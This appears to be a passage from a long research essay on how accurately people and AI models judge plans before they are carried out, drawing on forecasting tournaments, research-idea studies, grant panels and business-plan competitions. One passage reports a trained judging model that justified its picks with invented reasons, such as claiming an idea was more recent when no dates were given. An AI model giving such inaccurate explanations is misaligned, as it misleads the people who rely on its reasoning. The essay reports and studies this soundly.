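AI forecasts are much cheaper, though. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for one that takes ten minutes. At that price, the managing director could get forecasts for every stage of fifty plans, including plans that no human judge would have had time to read.

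### Forecasts that depend on a choice

Before using those forecasts, she would need to know whether they are relevant to her question. Most tournament questions are about whether something will happen, but someone judging a plan needs to know what will happen *if* the company carries it out. If the company turns the plan down, nobody learns what it would have led to.

Tetlock and colleagues concede to one of their critics, the political scientist Paul Poast, that knowing there is a 30% chance of Iran going nuclear is much less useful to a government than knowing how lifting sanctions or threatening an attack would change that chance.

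AI systems seem to be worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a 2026 blog post from Astral Codex Ten, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that the AIs of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

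A conditional forecast can also be accurate and still mislead. Suppose that 60% of companies that developed their own membrane succeeded. That doesn't mean developing one gives the filter company a 60% chance, because companies with excellent laboratories are more likely to try. The judge needs a causal forecast, which predicts what the choice itself would change. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* makes the same distinction, directing customers to a separate tool when they control the condition, such as how much to fund a project.

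*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) describes a benchmark that runs a simulated world with and without an intervention, so predictions about the intervention's effects can be checked against both outcomes. In a pilot with Claude Opus 4.5, one real intervention made the forecasts much less accurate, while a placebo that changed nothing in the simulation left them about as accurate as before. This suggests that the model could handle the wording of a conditional question but reasoned badly about the consequences. The pilot was small and other models have since surpassed Claude Opus 4.5, so the result shows a possible weakness rather than the current state of AI forecasting.

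Randomised trials provide real cases, because they measure what an intervention changed by comparing people who received it with people who didn't. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked language models to predict such effects from descriptions of research projects. The predictions were substantially more accurate than assuming no effect or the average effect found in other papers. This is the most encouraging evidence for AI judges, since it concerns the results of actions. But a trial usually tests one intervention that is already precisely defined, while the filter plan combines several that depend on each other.

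Muehlhauser's comparison between Tetlock's questions and his own employer's shows another difference. Tetlock's questions had exact wording, a fixed set of answers and usually some history from which to estimate a base rate, meaning how often such events happen. Open Philanthropy's staff forecast the results of grants, and the factors that matter most to a grant are often too costly to define exactly. The staff wrote their questions quickly and rarely had clear base rates. A company judging a product plan is closer to the grantmaker's position. (A forecasting tournament on Kickstarter campaigns comes closer to judging plans than most do.)

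Some habits that help forecasters win tournaments may also be less useful for judging plans. Metaculus's instructions to its own bots remind them that good forecasters put extra weight on things staying as they are, since the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for predicting whether a border will move, but every ambitious plan aims to change something, so it lowers the forecast chance of success for all of them without helping the judge tell which is best. It can also fail in fast-moving fields. Astral Codex Ten reports that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and suggests that starting from historical rates may work worse there than reasoning from a few general principles.

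### Forecasting one's own plan

Forecasters in all these tournaments assess events they didn't plan, whereas planners have to forecast the results of their own ideas. An informal exercise by Raymond Arnold, who runs planning workshops, suggests how that can go wrong.

Arnold used *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game that players normally learn by moving around and experimenting. He asked people to write a complete solution before making any move, and to give each step a probability. Three junior AI safety researchers tried this with him separately. Each studied a level and decided that it looked impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true. Each gave that assumption a probability of about 70%, carried out the plan, and failed. They then failed twice more with new plans and new assumptions. All nine predictions were wrong, though nearly all had been given a probability of 70%. If the predictions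 had been independent and each had really had a 70% chance of being right, all nine would be wrong about once in 50,000 times.

The participants apparently treated their need for the assumption as a reason to believe it. Some said that they wouldn't normally have thought it likely, but that the level was unsolvable without it. This reasoning has some merit in a puzzle game, because the designer guarantees a solution. If only one assumption makes a solution possible, it must be true. But the participants were wrong to think they had ruled out every alternative. A company has no guarantee that its problem can be solved, and there may be no way to sell a $40 filter at a profit.

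A later group, which included more experienced people, did better. One person solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given their plan a suitably low probability of success. A third made three attempts, giving each about a 50% chance of success, and was surprised each time by where the plan went wrong.

This was a teaching exercise with a handful of participants, no comparison group and a game designed to mislead its players. Readers of Arnold's account disagreed about the lesson. One argued that the anecdotes show only that abstract reasoning about unfamiliar subjects is hard, which would undermine pessimistic conclusions as much as optimistic ones. Another replied that the errors weren't random, because people repeatedly overrated whatever their plan needed.

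If that is right, a separate judge who knows no more than the planner might still be more accurate, because she has no plan of her own to defend. The managing director could easily test this by asking a chemist how likely a membrane of this type is to work in hard water, without mentioning that an 18-month project depends on the answer. Arnold didn't ask outsiders to rate his participants' plans, so his exercise can't show whether they would have been more accurate.

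### Whether unpredictability limits good planners

Poor forecasting affects people who make plans as well as those who judge them. In a 2022 essay, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that the difficulty of forecasting limits how much a highly capable AI system could gain from better long-term planning. They reasoned that small, unforeseeable events accumulate until extra intelligence no longer improves a prediction. Weather forecasts, for example, become no better than random after about 15 days, however good the forecaster. They therefore expected AI systems to have their main advantage in short-term, well-defined tasks. They also pointed out that chief executives, who plan for the long term, are not the people with the highest IQs.

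If nobody can foresee the distant future well, however capable they are, then long-horizon plans are easier to judge. A supervisor would lose little by failing to follow a very capable planner's reasoning that far ahead.

One reply to the essay accepted that AI systems will probably be relatively better at short, well-defined decisions, but rejected the inference the essay drew from chief executives. Chief executives tend to be quite intelligent, even if they aren't the most intelligent people, and they also rely on experience and on abilities that IQ tests don't capture. Companies also choose them imperfectly. Their high pay, and the fact that they can move between companies, suggest that ability matters a good deal in the job. The reply treated the limits on prediction as a question of degree that general arguments can't settle.

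Tetlock's results suggest that how much specialist knowledge helps varies by subject. On nuclear weapons, specialists' lead over generalists grew from 0.05 at five years to 0.08 at 25 years, because the generalists' accuracy declined faster. On border changes, specialists had no significant lead. So in some subjects, a longer horizon may increase the advantage of knowing more.

A planner who expects surprises can also improve a plan without predicting what they will be. The planner can choose a membrane that works with several kinds of machine, keep some money in reserve, or stop after seven months if the laboratory fails. These choices may also be easier to judge than the forecast, since the managing director can see from the document whether the plan still works if the first choice of machine doesn't.

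## How well research plans are judged before the work is done

To measure how well judges forecast the results of plans, someone has to carry out the plans, including those the judges disliked. This is easier in machine learning than in most of business or engineering, because an experiment may need only a computer and a few weeks of work.

### Carrying out 43 research ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran such a test in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, using 43 ideas for improving language models' answers by changing the instructions, or prompts, that people give them. Researchers wrote 19 of the ideas, and an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24. In an earlier study, experts had scored the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing who or what wrote them, and had given the AI's ideas higher scores.

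Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea on a topic they preferred. The researchers had three months and spent an average of 103 hours writing code, running the experiments and describing the results in a four-page paper. They could change details such as the test data but not the method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Four or five of them reviewed each project.

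The table gives the average scores before and after the work, and the correlation between the two across the ideas in each group.

| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Correlation | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −0.02 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −0.32 | 4.40 | 4.48 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 |
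| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 |

Reviewers had expected the AI's ideas to be clearly more effective than the human ones, but they weren't once carried out. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The overall score of the human ideas also fell, by 0.63 points, perhaps because reviewers are stricter with a finished paper than with a proposal. But that strictness should affect both groups, so it can't explain the larger drop of 1.98 points for the AI's ideas.

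This is good evidence that reviewers overrated the AI's ideas relative to the human ones, but much weaker evidence that the AI's ideas were worse. When Si and colleagues averaged the reviews of each idea, the scores given after the projects were finished showed no statistically significant differences between the two groups. Most of the differences became significant when they counted all 181 reviews separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent evidence about whether AI or human ideas are better.

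The correlations give little sign that reviewers could tell the better ideas from the worse ones within each group. A judge whose predictions correlated with the results at 0.17, the highest figure for predicted effectiveness, would pick the better of two ideas about 55% of the time. The AI's ideas that excited reviewers most before the work was done tended to excite them less than the others afterwards.

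However, with only 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value between about −0.25 and 0.54. The reviewers' judgments may have been useless or fairly good, and even the −0.32 for excitement could be due to chance. Disagreement between reviewers also pulls the correlations towards zero, since an idea's score depends partly on who read it.

### What the reviewers had missed

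Many reviewers of the original ideas had avoided forecasting the outcome. One called it "pretty hard to predict" and wrote that the paper would deserve a place at any conference if the experiments succeeded. This reviewer assessed only how good the result would be if the idea worked. A judge who did the same with the filter company's new membrane would rate it on the $12 million gain and ignore the 79% chance of failure.

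Once there were results, reviewers relied on them heavily. For example, an AI idea called Empathetic Cascading Networks did not work markedly better than a basic prompt asking for empathy, and received a low overall score. Reviewers also noticed weaknesses they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals, such as missing comparisons with existing methods, high computing requirements and results that were unlikely to carry over to other tasks.

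The reviewers might have found some of these problems without any experiments. One of the AI's plans called for a dataset that doesn't exist, which a careful reader could have discovered in a few minutes. So the reviewers failed partly at checking whether the plans were sound, which more time might have fixed, and partly at predicting how well the methods would perform.

Reviewers also gave the AI's plans credit for expensive steps that were never carried out. One plan proposed recruiting native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, and a reviewer praised this as a potentially major contribution. The researcher who carried out the plan used a language model as the rater instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. The same thing happened to six of the 24 AI ideas and to none of the human ones. This doesn't explain the main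 result, though, because when Si and colleagues left out those six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores.

All the ideas were about prompting and were designed to fit into three months, so the study is weak evidence about projects that need years or a laboratory. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also well behind current models, whose plans may deserve higher scores. The final scores were still opinions, although the reviewers had experimental results to consider.

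Even so, Si and colleagues' study is a reason to be cautious about untested expert preferences, such as the preference for the trained model's plans in Goel and colleagues' study. Si and colleagues' reviewers also preferred the AI's ideas at first, but that preference disappeared once people had carried out the ideas.

### Grant panels

Funding agencies have much larger samples, since they score thousands of applications and can follow the projects they fund. In *Big names or big ideas*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 research grants that the US National Institutes of Health funded between 1980 and 2008. Among these grants, a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents building on the research. Scores still predicted results after Li and Agha controlled for the applicants' earlier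 publications, institutions and career stage, so the panels were apparently judging more than the applicants' reputations.

Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) reached a much less favourable conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, which panels had ranked in roughly the top fifth of applications. Within this group, the scores were poor at distinguishing more productive grants from less productive ones.

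Both findings can be right, because a correlation shrinks when a sample includes only the top scorers. Suppose review scores and later results both followed bell curves and had a correlation of 0.4 across all applications. Among the best-scoring fifth, the correlation would be 0.2, because the scores in that group are close together while the results still vary for reasons the panel couldn't foresee.

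Li and Agha's sample had the same limitation to a lesser degree, since it contained only funded grants. Their figures may therefore understate how well panels separate good applications from hopeless ones. This is hard to confirm because rejected applications rarely produce results to compare.

The narrower sample is still the relevant one for many decisions. Fang and colleagues pointed out that agencies often fund only about 10% of applications, so a panel spends much of its effort choosing among projects that all look strong. A panel might be good at rejecting the worst half and still do little better than a lottery at choosing between the best tenth and the next tenth.

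Si and colleagues avoided this problem by having researchers carry out ideas regardless of their scores. Their sample was very small, unlike the enormous samples in the grant studies, which the judges had already filtered.

Citations also vary greatly between projects, so an average difference of 15% is valuable to an agency that funds thousands of grants but little help to a company choosing between two membranes.

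### Learning from experiments that others have run

The 43 projects took more than 4,000 hours of work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, got results with less work by using experiments already published in conference papers. They collected pairs of methods that the same paper had compared on at least three benchmarks (standard tests), and asked which method had done better on more of them. One pair consisted of two techniques for getting a language model to break its own rules.

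They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained the existing model further) on 6,000 pairs and gave it a search tool that found and summarised earlier research. On 1,585 new pairs, this system picked the winner 77% of the time. Every new pair included at least one method published after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's original training data ended, so the model couldn't simply repeat an answer from that data.

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts in natural-language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Five experts judged each of 45 NLP pairs, taking about nine minutes per pair. Their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the system.

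The experts got 22 of the 45 pairs right and the system got 29, so luck could account for part of the difference. The most accurate experts on each topic got 60% right, but Wen and colleagues could identify them only after seeing the answers. These 45 pairs were harder for the system than the rest of the test, so comparing its 77% with the experts' 48.9% would exaggerate its lead.

The five experts agreed with each other only slightly more than they would have by chance, so they didn't share a strong but mistaken view either. On average, an expert agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time, because each person's own vote counts towards it.

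### Why untrained models did badly

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored only 51.9% with the same search tool, and other leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did about as badly. The scores were low partly because Wen and colleagues showed each pair to the model twice, with the order of the two methods reversed, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right method both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%.

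A model with some knowledge can therefore still score near 50%. If it gave the same answer in both orders for 70% of the pairs, and was right about three-quarters of those, it would score about 52%. Its main weakness would be that its answers changed with the order of the options.

When the search tool supplied only the abstracts of earlier papers, GPT-4.1 tended to favour older methods, and its accuracy on a sample of 600 pairs was 38.8%. Its accuracy rose to 53.0% when the tool summarised whole papers. Training the model on its own written reasoning didn't help, probably because the reasoning was poor.

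Wen and colleagues concluded that GPT-4.1 needed training to bring out an ability it already had. Older models seem to have had less of it. The same training raised GPT-3.5 from 45.0% to only 53.7%, perhaps because the model was less capable or because its knowledge of AI research ended in 2021.

### What published comparisons leave out

A collection of published methods excludes most of the ideas a funder would want to avoid. Researchers usually abandon an idea that fails its early tests, so it never appears in a paper. The judge sees only methods that somebody thought worth writing up or using as a comparison.

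The descriptions also come from finished papers. By then, the researchers may have changed the method several times in response to their experiments, so the descriptions include what they learned. A judge reading a real proposal sees an earlier, vaguer version of the method.

Papers usually report that their own new method beats the older ones, so a judge could score well by recognising which method is new. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about as accurate when the older method had won. Adding a famous laboratory's name to the description of the losing method didn't mislead it. But surface features helped somewhat. A language model suggested 289 features that might give the answer away, such as more specialised or more mathematical descriptions. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time when a feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it didn't.

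A fairer test used unpublished work from the project in which researchers had spent about 100 hours on each idea. Wen and colleagues paired each new idea with the existing method it was supposed to beat, which gave 33 pairs after they removed ties. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%. That is encouraging, but random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. If most of the new ideas had failed, a judge could also have scored well by always picking the existing method.

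### Predicting benchmark wins in 2026

Much smaller models can now learn to predict published results about as accurately. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of methods from online leaderboards, which rank methods by their score on a benchmark. They trained models with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The best of these models picked the higher-scoring method in 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training for the task. Mule and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

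Accuracy depended on how far apart the two methods' scores were. The best model got 70.9% of the closest pairs right and about 85% of the others. A judge that can tell clear winners from clear losers may still be much less useful for choosing between two promising plans.

The 77.1% also doesn't quite measure forecasting. Mule and colleagues kept the test ideas out of the training data, but they drew both sets from the same years and often from the same leaderboards. The model could therefore have learned which kinds of method did well on a benchmark in a given year and applied that to other methods from the same year.

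The small models did less well on unfamiliar material. On the pairs Wen and colleagues collected, the best of them scored 67.5%. On recent pairs from outside NLP, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the best scored 49%, barely ahead of GPT-5's 46%. That is well above guessing, but the lower score suggests that much of what the models had learned was specific to one field.

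Some of the models also had to explain their choices, and the explanations weren't always useful. One version learned to write less and less, and would justify a choice by saying that an idea was more recent when neither description contained a date. It was still right 71% of the time. A manager would have some reason to trust its choices given that record, but she couldn't learn from its explanations what was wrong with a plan.

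*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026) reports similar findings from earlier work. Language models pick the better of two machine-learning solutions more often than chance but far from perfectly, and models trained on past outcomes do best at judging research ideas. The paper also cites evidence that giving a model records of past experiments improves its predictions. A company that keeps good records of its own failed membranes may therefore get better judgements than one that relies on published research.

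### Predicting citations

A method can win on a benchmark and have no influence, so some researchers train judges to predict citations instead. For *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 700,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one with significantly more citations than the other. After training, a 30-billion-parameter model identified the more cited paper in 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7%. It did equally well on papers from 2025, which were published after the period its training data covered.

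GPT-5.4 Thinking, a leading general-purpose model, scored 81.6% on this task without any of this training, nearly matching the specialised judge. An earlier project, *TastyBench*, found that leading models were quite bad at predicting how fast papers gather citations, though it also suggested that citations may be a poor measure of good research.

Neither result on its own shows that a model can judge a plan. Tong and colleagues gave their judge the titles and abstracts of finished papers. An abstract usually includes the findings, so the task was closer to reviewing a finished paper than to deciding whether to fund a proposal. Citations also depend on how many people work on a topic, so a judge can do well by knowing which topics are popular. Tong and colleagues tried to limit this effect by comparing papers on similar topics and papers linked to the same researcher, and training still improved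 accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points.

Their judge was even better at predicting the review scores of papers submitted to a major AI conference, which it had never trained on. It picked the higher-scoring paper 88.5% of the time. This suggests that it had learned what researchers admire, which may not be the same as what works.

### Resemblance to later papers

Another approach is to test whether an AI system's ideas resemble the work researchers go on to do. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models the research literature up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science. They then compared the proposals with papers published in 2026, using the similarity among those papers as the benchmark. The proposals reached about 26% of that benchmark in the earlier research they cited and 18% in their ideas. The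 proposals often addressed the same problems as the papers but rarely proposed the same methods.

Resemblance to human ideas was a poor guide to quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas, yet it received the lowest ratings when experts reviewed a sample of the proposals. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a similarly puzzling result in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, where an older open model, Qwen2.5, scored higher than GPT-4.1 and also wrote broader forecasts. A vague idea resembles more papers than a precise one, but Li and colleagues couldn't determine how much this had helped Qwen2.5.

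A proposal that resembles no published paper might also be a good idea that nobody has tried. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) object in *What Proves You Wrong* that comparing an idea with a later paper rewards a system for rediscovering the one approach researchers happened to take. They ask that each proposal specify in advance which experimental result would prove it wrong, so that judges have something definite to assess.

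Zhong and colleagues looked for overlooked good ideas by asking experts to rate AI proposals and 2026 papers without telling them which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the experts gave the AI proposals 50 for expected success and the papers 71. Proposals that resembled no human paper scored lowest, at 47. This counts against the view that the AI systems were ahead of their time, but the ratings were forecasts, and nobody carried out the proposals. The experts also correctly suspected AI authorship in 86% of their reviews of AI proposals, which may have affected their ratings.

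### Agreement with experts

Some tests measure whether a model agrees with experts, without using the results of the research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers which they preferred. They estimated that an experienced researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

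A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and thought the model also had too little chance to think or look things up. With more effort, both might give different answers.

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask a narrower question, whether a proposal's methods are sound, which experts can answer more reliably from a document. They reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a conference and recorded the reviewers' judgments of how sound the methods were. According to Zhong and colleagues' summary of this work, AI judges rated unsound ideas as sound.

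High agreement with experts would be useful if experts were good at forecasting, but a model that agreed perfectly with Si and colleagues' reviewers would have overrated the AI's ideas just as they did. A judge that predicts whether the managing director's membrane will clog is much more valuable to her than one that predicts what polymer chemists will think of it.

### Judging compared with devising

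Nearly all of these studies measure only how well people or AI systems judge ideas, so their accuracy figures can't show whether judging ideas is easier than coming up with them.

There is some evidence that devising good research is hard too. In Si and colleagues' study, ideas from human experts scored an average of 4.78 for effectiveness, on a scale where 5 meant mixed results with small gains. On average, then, the experts' ideas hardly improved on existing methods, so the judges' poor performance doesn't mean that judging research is harder than devising it.

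Published researchers regularly come up with methods that win, while experts reading about those methods can't pick the winner. This doesn't show that devising a winning method is easier than picking one, because the researchers, unlike the judges, could try a method, see it fail and change it before anyone else read about it. A fair comparison would require researchers to submit their first idea without running anything, as the human experts in Si and colleagues' study did.

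The study does show that a judge's accuracy can depend on who or what wrote the plan. Its reviewers' average prediction of effectiveness was about right for the human ideas but nearly two points too high for the AI's. Reviewers with a good record on a company's engineers' proposals may therefore be less reliable with an AI system's. They may have learned to trust signs of quality, such as an ambitious experiment or a clear explanation, that an AI system can produce without having a good idea.

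*rTaste* (2026) tests one AI agent on both devising experiments and judging them beforehand. The agent reads a new paper and proposes five inexpensive follow-up experiments. Before any of them runs, it forecasts whether each will reach a preset threshold and ranks all five. Having the model work as a research team instead of a single researcher didn't produce measurably better experiments on average. Because the experiments are inexpensive, researchers could adapt this design to compare devising experiments with choosing among them at equal effort.

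## How well business plans and strategies are judged before launch

Business plans take years to test, and few companies carry out enough of them to learn how well they judge them. Business plan competitions help because they produce hundreds of plans at once, with scores that judges recorded before anyone knew the results.

### A competition in Nigeria

In 2011, 23,844 people applied to YouWiN!, a Nigerian competition for people aged 40 or younger who wanted to start or expand a business. The organisers offered the top 6,000 a four-day training course and then received 4,517 business plans. Twenty judges familiar with Nigerian business scored the plans without knowing who had written them. The average plan ran to 13,000 words plus spreadsheets, and judges usually took 30 to 45 minutes to mark one. The 1,200 winners received grants averaging almost $50,000.

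McKenzie and Sansone (2019), in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, compared the scores with how 2,128 of the businesses were doing three years later. They analysed winners and non-winners separately because the grants made a large difference. About 94% of the winners were running a business by then, compared with 58% of the others.

Among the non-winners, higher scores went with slightly lower survival, employment, sales and profit, although chance could explain these differences. Among the winners, the scores predicted employment but not survival, sales or profit. They accounted for only about 2% of the variation in employment, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant once McKenzie and Sansone adjusted for the larger grants that high scorers received. With about a thousand businesses in each group, they would probably have detected even a correlation of 0.1.

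The businesses were different enough to tell apart. Among the winners still operating, a business at the 90th percentile earned about 100 times the profit of one at the 10th.

McKenzie and Sansone also trained three machine-learning methods on up to 566 facts about each applicant and tested their predictions on businesses left out of the training. Predicting that every non-winner's business would survive was correct 58.8% of the time, and predictions based on the judges' scores were no more accurate. The machine-learning predictions were correct 60.2% to 66.2% of the time. Predictions based on the founder's score on the Raven test, a set of 12 abstract-reasoning puzzles, were slightly more accurate, at 67.1%.

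Among the non-winners, the judges' mark for the owner's ability to manage predicted all four results, while their mark for the plan's overall promise predicted none. The management mark was predictive mainly because owners who scored higher on it were more likely to still have a business.

### What earlier screening removes

Most weak applicants had probably left the competition before the judges read any plans. Only 5.5% of young Nigerians had a university education, compared with 64% of those invited to the training course. Education did not predict success among the people who remained, but it may still have been useful for selecting them.

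As with the grant panels, judges may be better at recognising hopeless plans than at choosing among promising ones. McKenzie and Sansone looked for signs of this but found that the lowest-scoring plans did no worse than the rest, even though judges had given some non-winners as little as 2 points out of 100. However, the sample included only 199 of the roughly 2,100 plans that missed the semi-final, so it is weaker evidence about bad plans than about good ones.

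### Where experts did better

Experts judged ventures with some success at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose Venture Mentoring Service gives free advice to people with early business ideas. A staff member writes a short summary of each idea, and volunteer mentors, mostly experienced entrepreneurs and executives, say whether they want to work on it. Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015), in *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, used the number of interested mentors to score 652 ventures that joined between 2005 and 2012, then checked which had reached regular sales by 2014.

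Overall, 22.4% of the ventures had reached regular sales. After Scott and colleagues allowed for industry, stage of development and other known features, a venture whose score was one standard deviation higher was 3.8 percentage points more likely to have done so. This advantage is real but small. I roughly calculate that if a judge with that much skill compared a venture that reached regular sales with one that didn't, they would pick the successful one about 56% of the time.

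The published version of the study, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (2020), covers 537 of these early ventures. Experts could tell better ventures from worse ones in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer products, consumer web and mobile, or business software. The filter company's plan belongs partly to both groups, since the membrane is a technical product but shoppers have to choose it over a familiar brand.

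Experts at the Inventor's Assistance Program, run by the Canadian Innovation Centre, rated each invention on 37 characteristics and then forecast its prospects. Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, checked the forecasts for 559 ideas and found that the forecasts accurately ranked the ideas by their chance of reaching the market.

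But the experts' probabilities were wrong. Åstebro and Koehler attribute this to the experts focusing on what made each idea different and neglecting how often new products succeed in general. A company deciding whether to fund any idea at all needs accurate probabilities as well as a correct ranking. The new membrane makes money on average only if its chance of success is above about 11%. If a judge puts that chance at 21% when it is really 7%, the company will invest in a plan that loses money on average, even if she is right that it is the best one available.

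A simple calculation can do much of what the experts do. In *The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics*, Astebro and Elhedhli (2006) imitated the experts with a model that counted an idea's good and bad features separately, and it correctly predicted 86.0% of outcomes in new cases. That figure needs to be compared with the base rate of failure, because if nine in ten inventions failed, a judge who rejected every one would be right 90% of the time.

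### Why the results differ

The Canadian and MIT studies measured whether an idea reached the market, while three of the four measures in Nigeria concerned how large or profitable a business became. An engineer can often tell from a description that a device won't work, but may have no idea whether a working one will sell a thousand units or a million. *Assessing the Commercial Viability of Seed- and Early-Stage Ventures* found that four of the 37 characteristics used in Canada were statistically significant: expected profitability, development risk, how well the product works and protection of its intellectual property. Three of these have a large technical component.

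The MIT programme also did very little screening, so its mentors saw a wider range of ideas. Each summary went to an average of 144 mentors, whereas a plan in Nigeria usually seems to have had a single marker. Scott and colleagues suggest that the mentors' accuracy came from combining many different opinions. It didn't depend on specialists, because interest from mentors with little or no experience in a venture's industry also predicted whether the venture succeeded.

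Judges can also influence the results they predict. Scott and colleagues point out that the Canadian inventors learned the experts' ratings of their ideas, so some may have given up because of a low rating. The MIT entrepreneurs never learned how many mentors were interested. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

Averaging judges' opinions can hide useful disagreement. In *Disagreement Predicts Startup Success*, Gius (2024) examined 67 venture competitions and found that the more the judges disagreed about a startup, the more likely it was to succeed. Gius argues that an idea everybody likes gives a company no advantage, because its competitors like it too. If this is right, a managing director should be more interested in a plan that two judges love and two hate than in one that all four find acceptable.

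### AI judges that agree with experts

Researchers often test AI judges of business plans by comparing them with human experts, which is much quicker than waiting for results. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, used two sets of 60 business models, one written by an AI system and the other submitted to a competition. Single AI judgements were often inconsistent and biased, but combining many of them produced rankings that resembled those of the experts. Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and strategic decision-making*, found a correlation of 0.52 between a language model's assessments of startup pitches and those of venture capitalists.

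As with research proposals, an AI judge's agreement with experts is useful only if the experts forecast well, and in Nigeria they didn't. If experts' scores had no correlation with results, an AI judge whose scores correlated with theirs at 0.52 could correlate with results anywhere from −0.85 to 0.85.

### The Kickstarter tournament

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared predictions by AI and human judges with the actual results of 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. The projects launched after the models' training data ended, and the judges finished their predictions while fundraising was still under way, so no model could have memorised the results.

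All the judges read the same summaries of about 500 words, which left out each project's name and the amount it had raised so far. Each language model compared every project with every other, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons. A group of 346 managers shared the same 870 comparisons, each judging three pairs. Three investors ranked all 30 projects on camera, without computer help.

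Csaszar and colleagues then compared each ranking with the amounts raised. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judge | Rank correlation with funds raised | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

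(The paper, which is still a draft, elsewhere gives the best investor's accuracy as about 60%, but 67% fits the correlation better.)

Gemini's lead over the managers is convincing, but its lead over the best investor is less certain, because with only 30 projects a gap that large could arise by chance about 6% of the time. Gemini was also the best of 19 models, while the best investor was one of only three, all MBA students or recent graduates. Still, several models beat every human judge. The strongest ones also did well on a second set of 26 projects, which no people judged, and stronger models have appeared since.

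A crude rule would have done well at this task. It always chooses a physical product over an app, a website or other software, and chooses at random if both projects are of the same kind. Judged by the amounts raised that Csaszar and colleagues list, the rule would on average put about 69% of the first set's pairs and about 67% of the second's in the right order, which is as good as the best investor. The best models must have used more information than this rule does, but the managers would have done much better by following it.

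The managers did better at finding the biggest successes. The five projects they ranked highest raised 85% as much as the true top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's choices. However, two projects, a ring for controlling a computer and a modular vacuum cleaner, accounted for 78% of the top five's total, so any judge who picked both would score well regardless of their other three picks.

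### Combining people with models

Csaszar and colleagues tested whether averaging the rankings of people and models would improve them. Combining Gemini with the best investor gave a correlation of 0.67, much higher than the investor's alone but lower than Gemini's alone. Combining Gemini with GPT-5 Mini gave 0.77, slightly higher than Gemini alone, but the difference could be due to chance. None of the larger groups of models or people beat Gemini.

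*AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026) reports that adding human judgement to a more accurate model makes the result worse, which the researchers call an "augmentation trap". But the average gave the investor's ranking the same weight as Gemini's, which is a poor way to combine a strong judge with a weaker one. People and models also never discussed a project, so an investor could not point out anything the model had missed.

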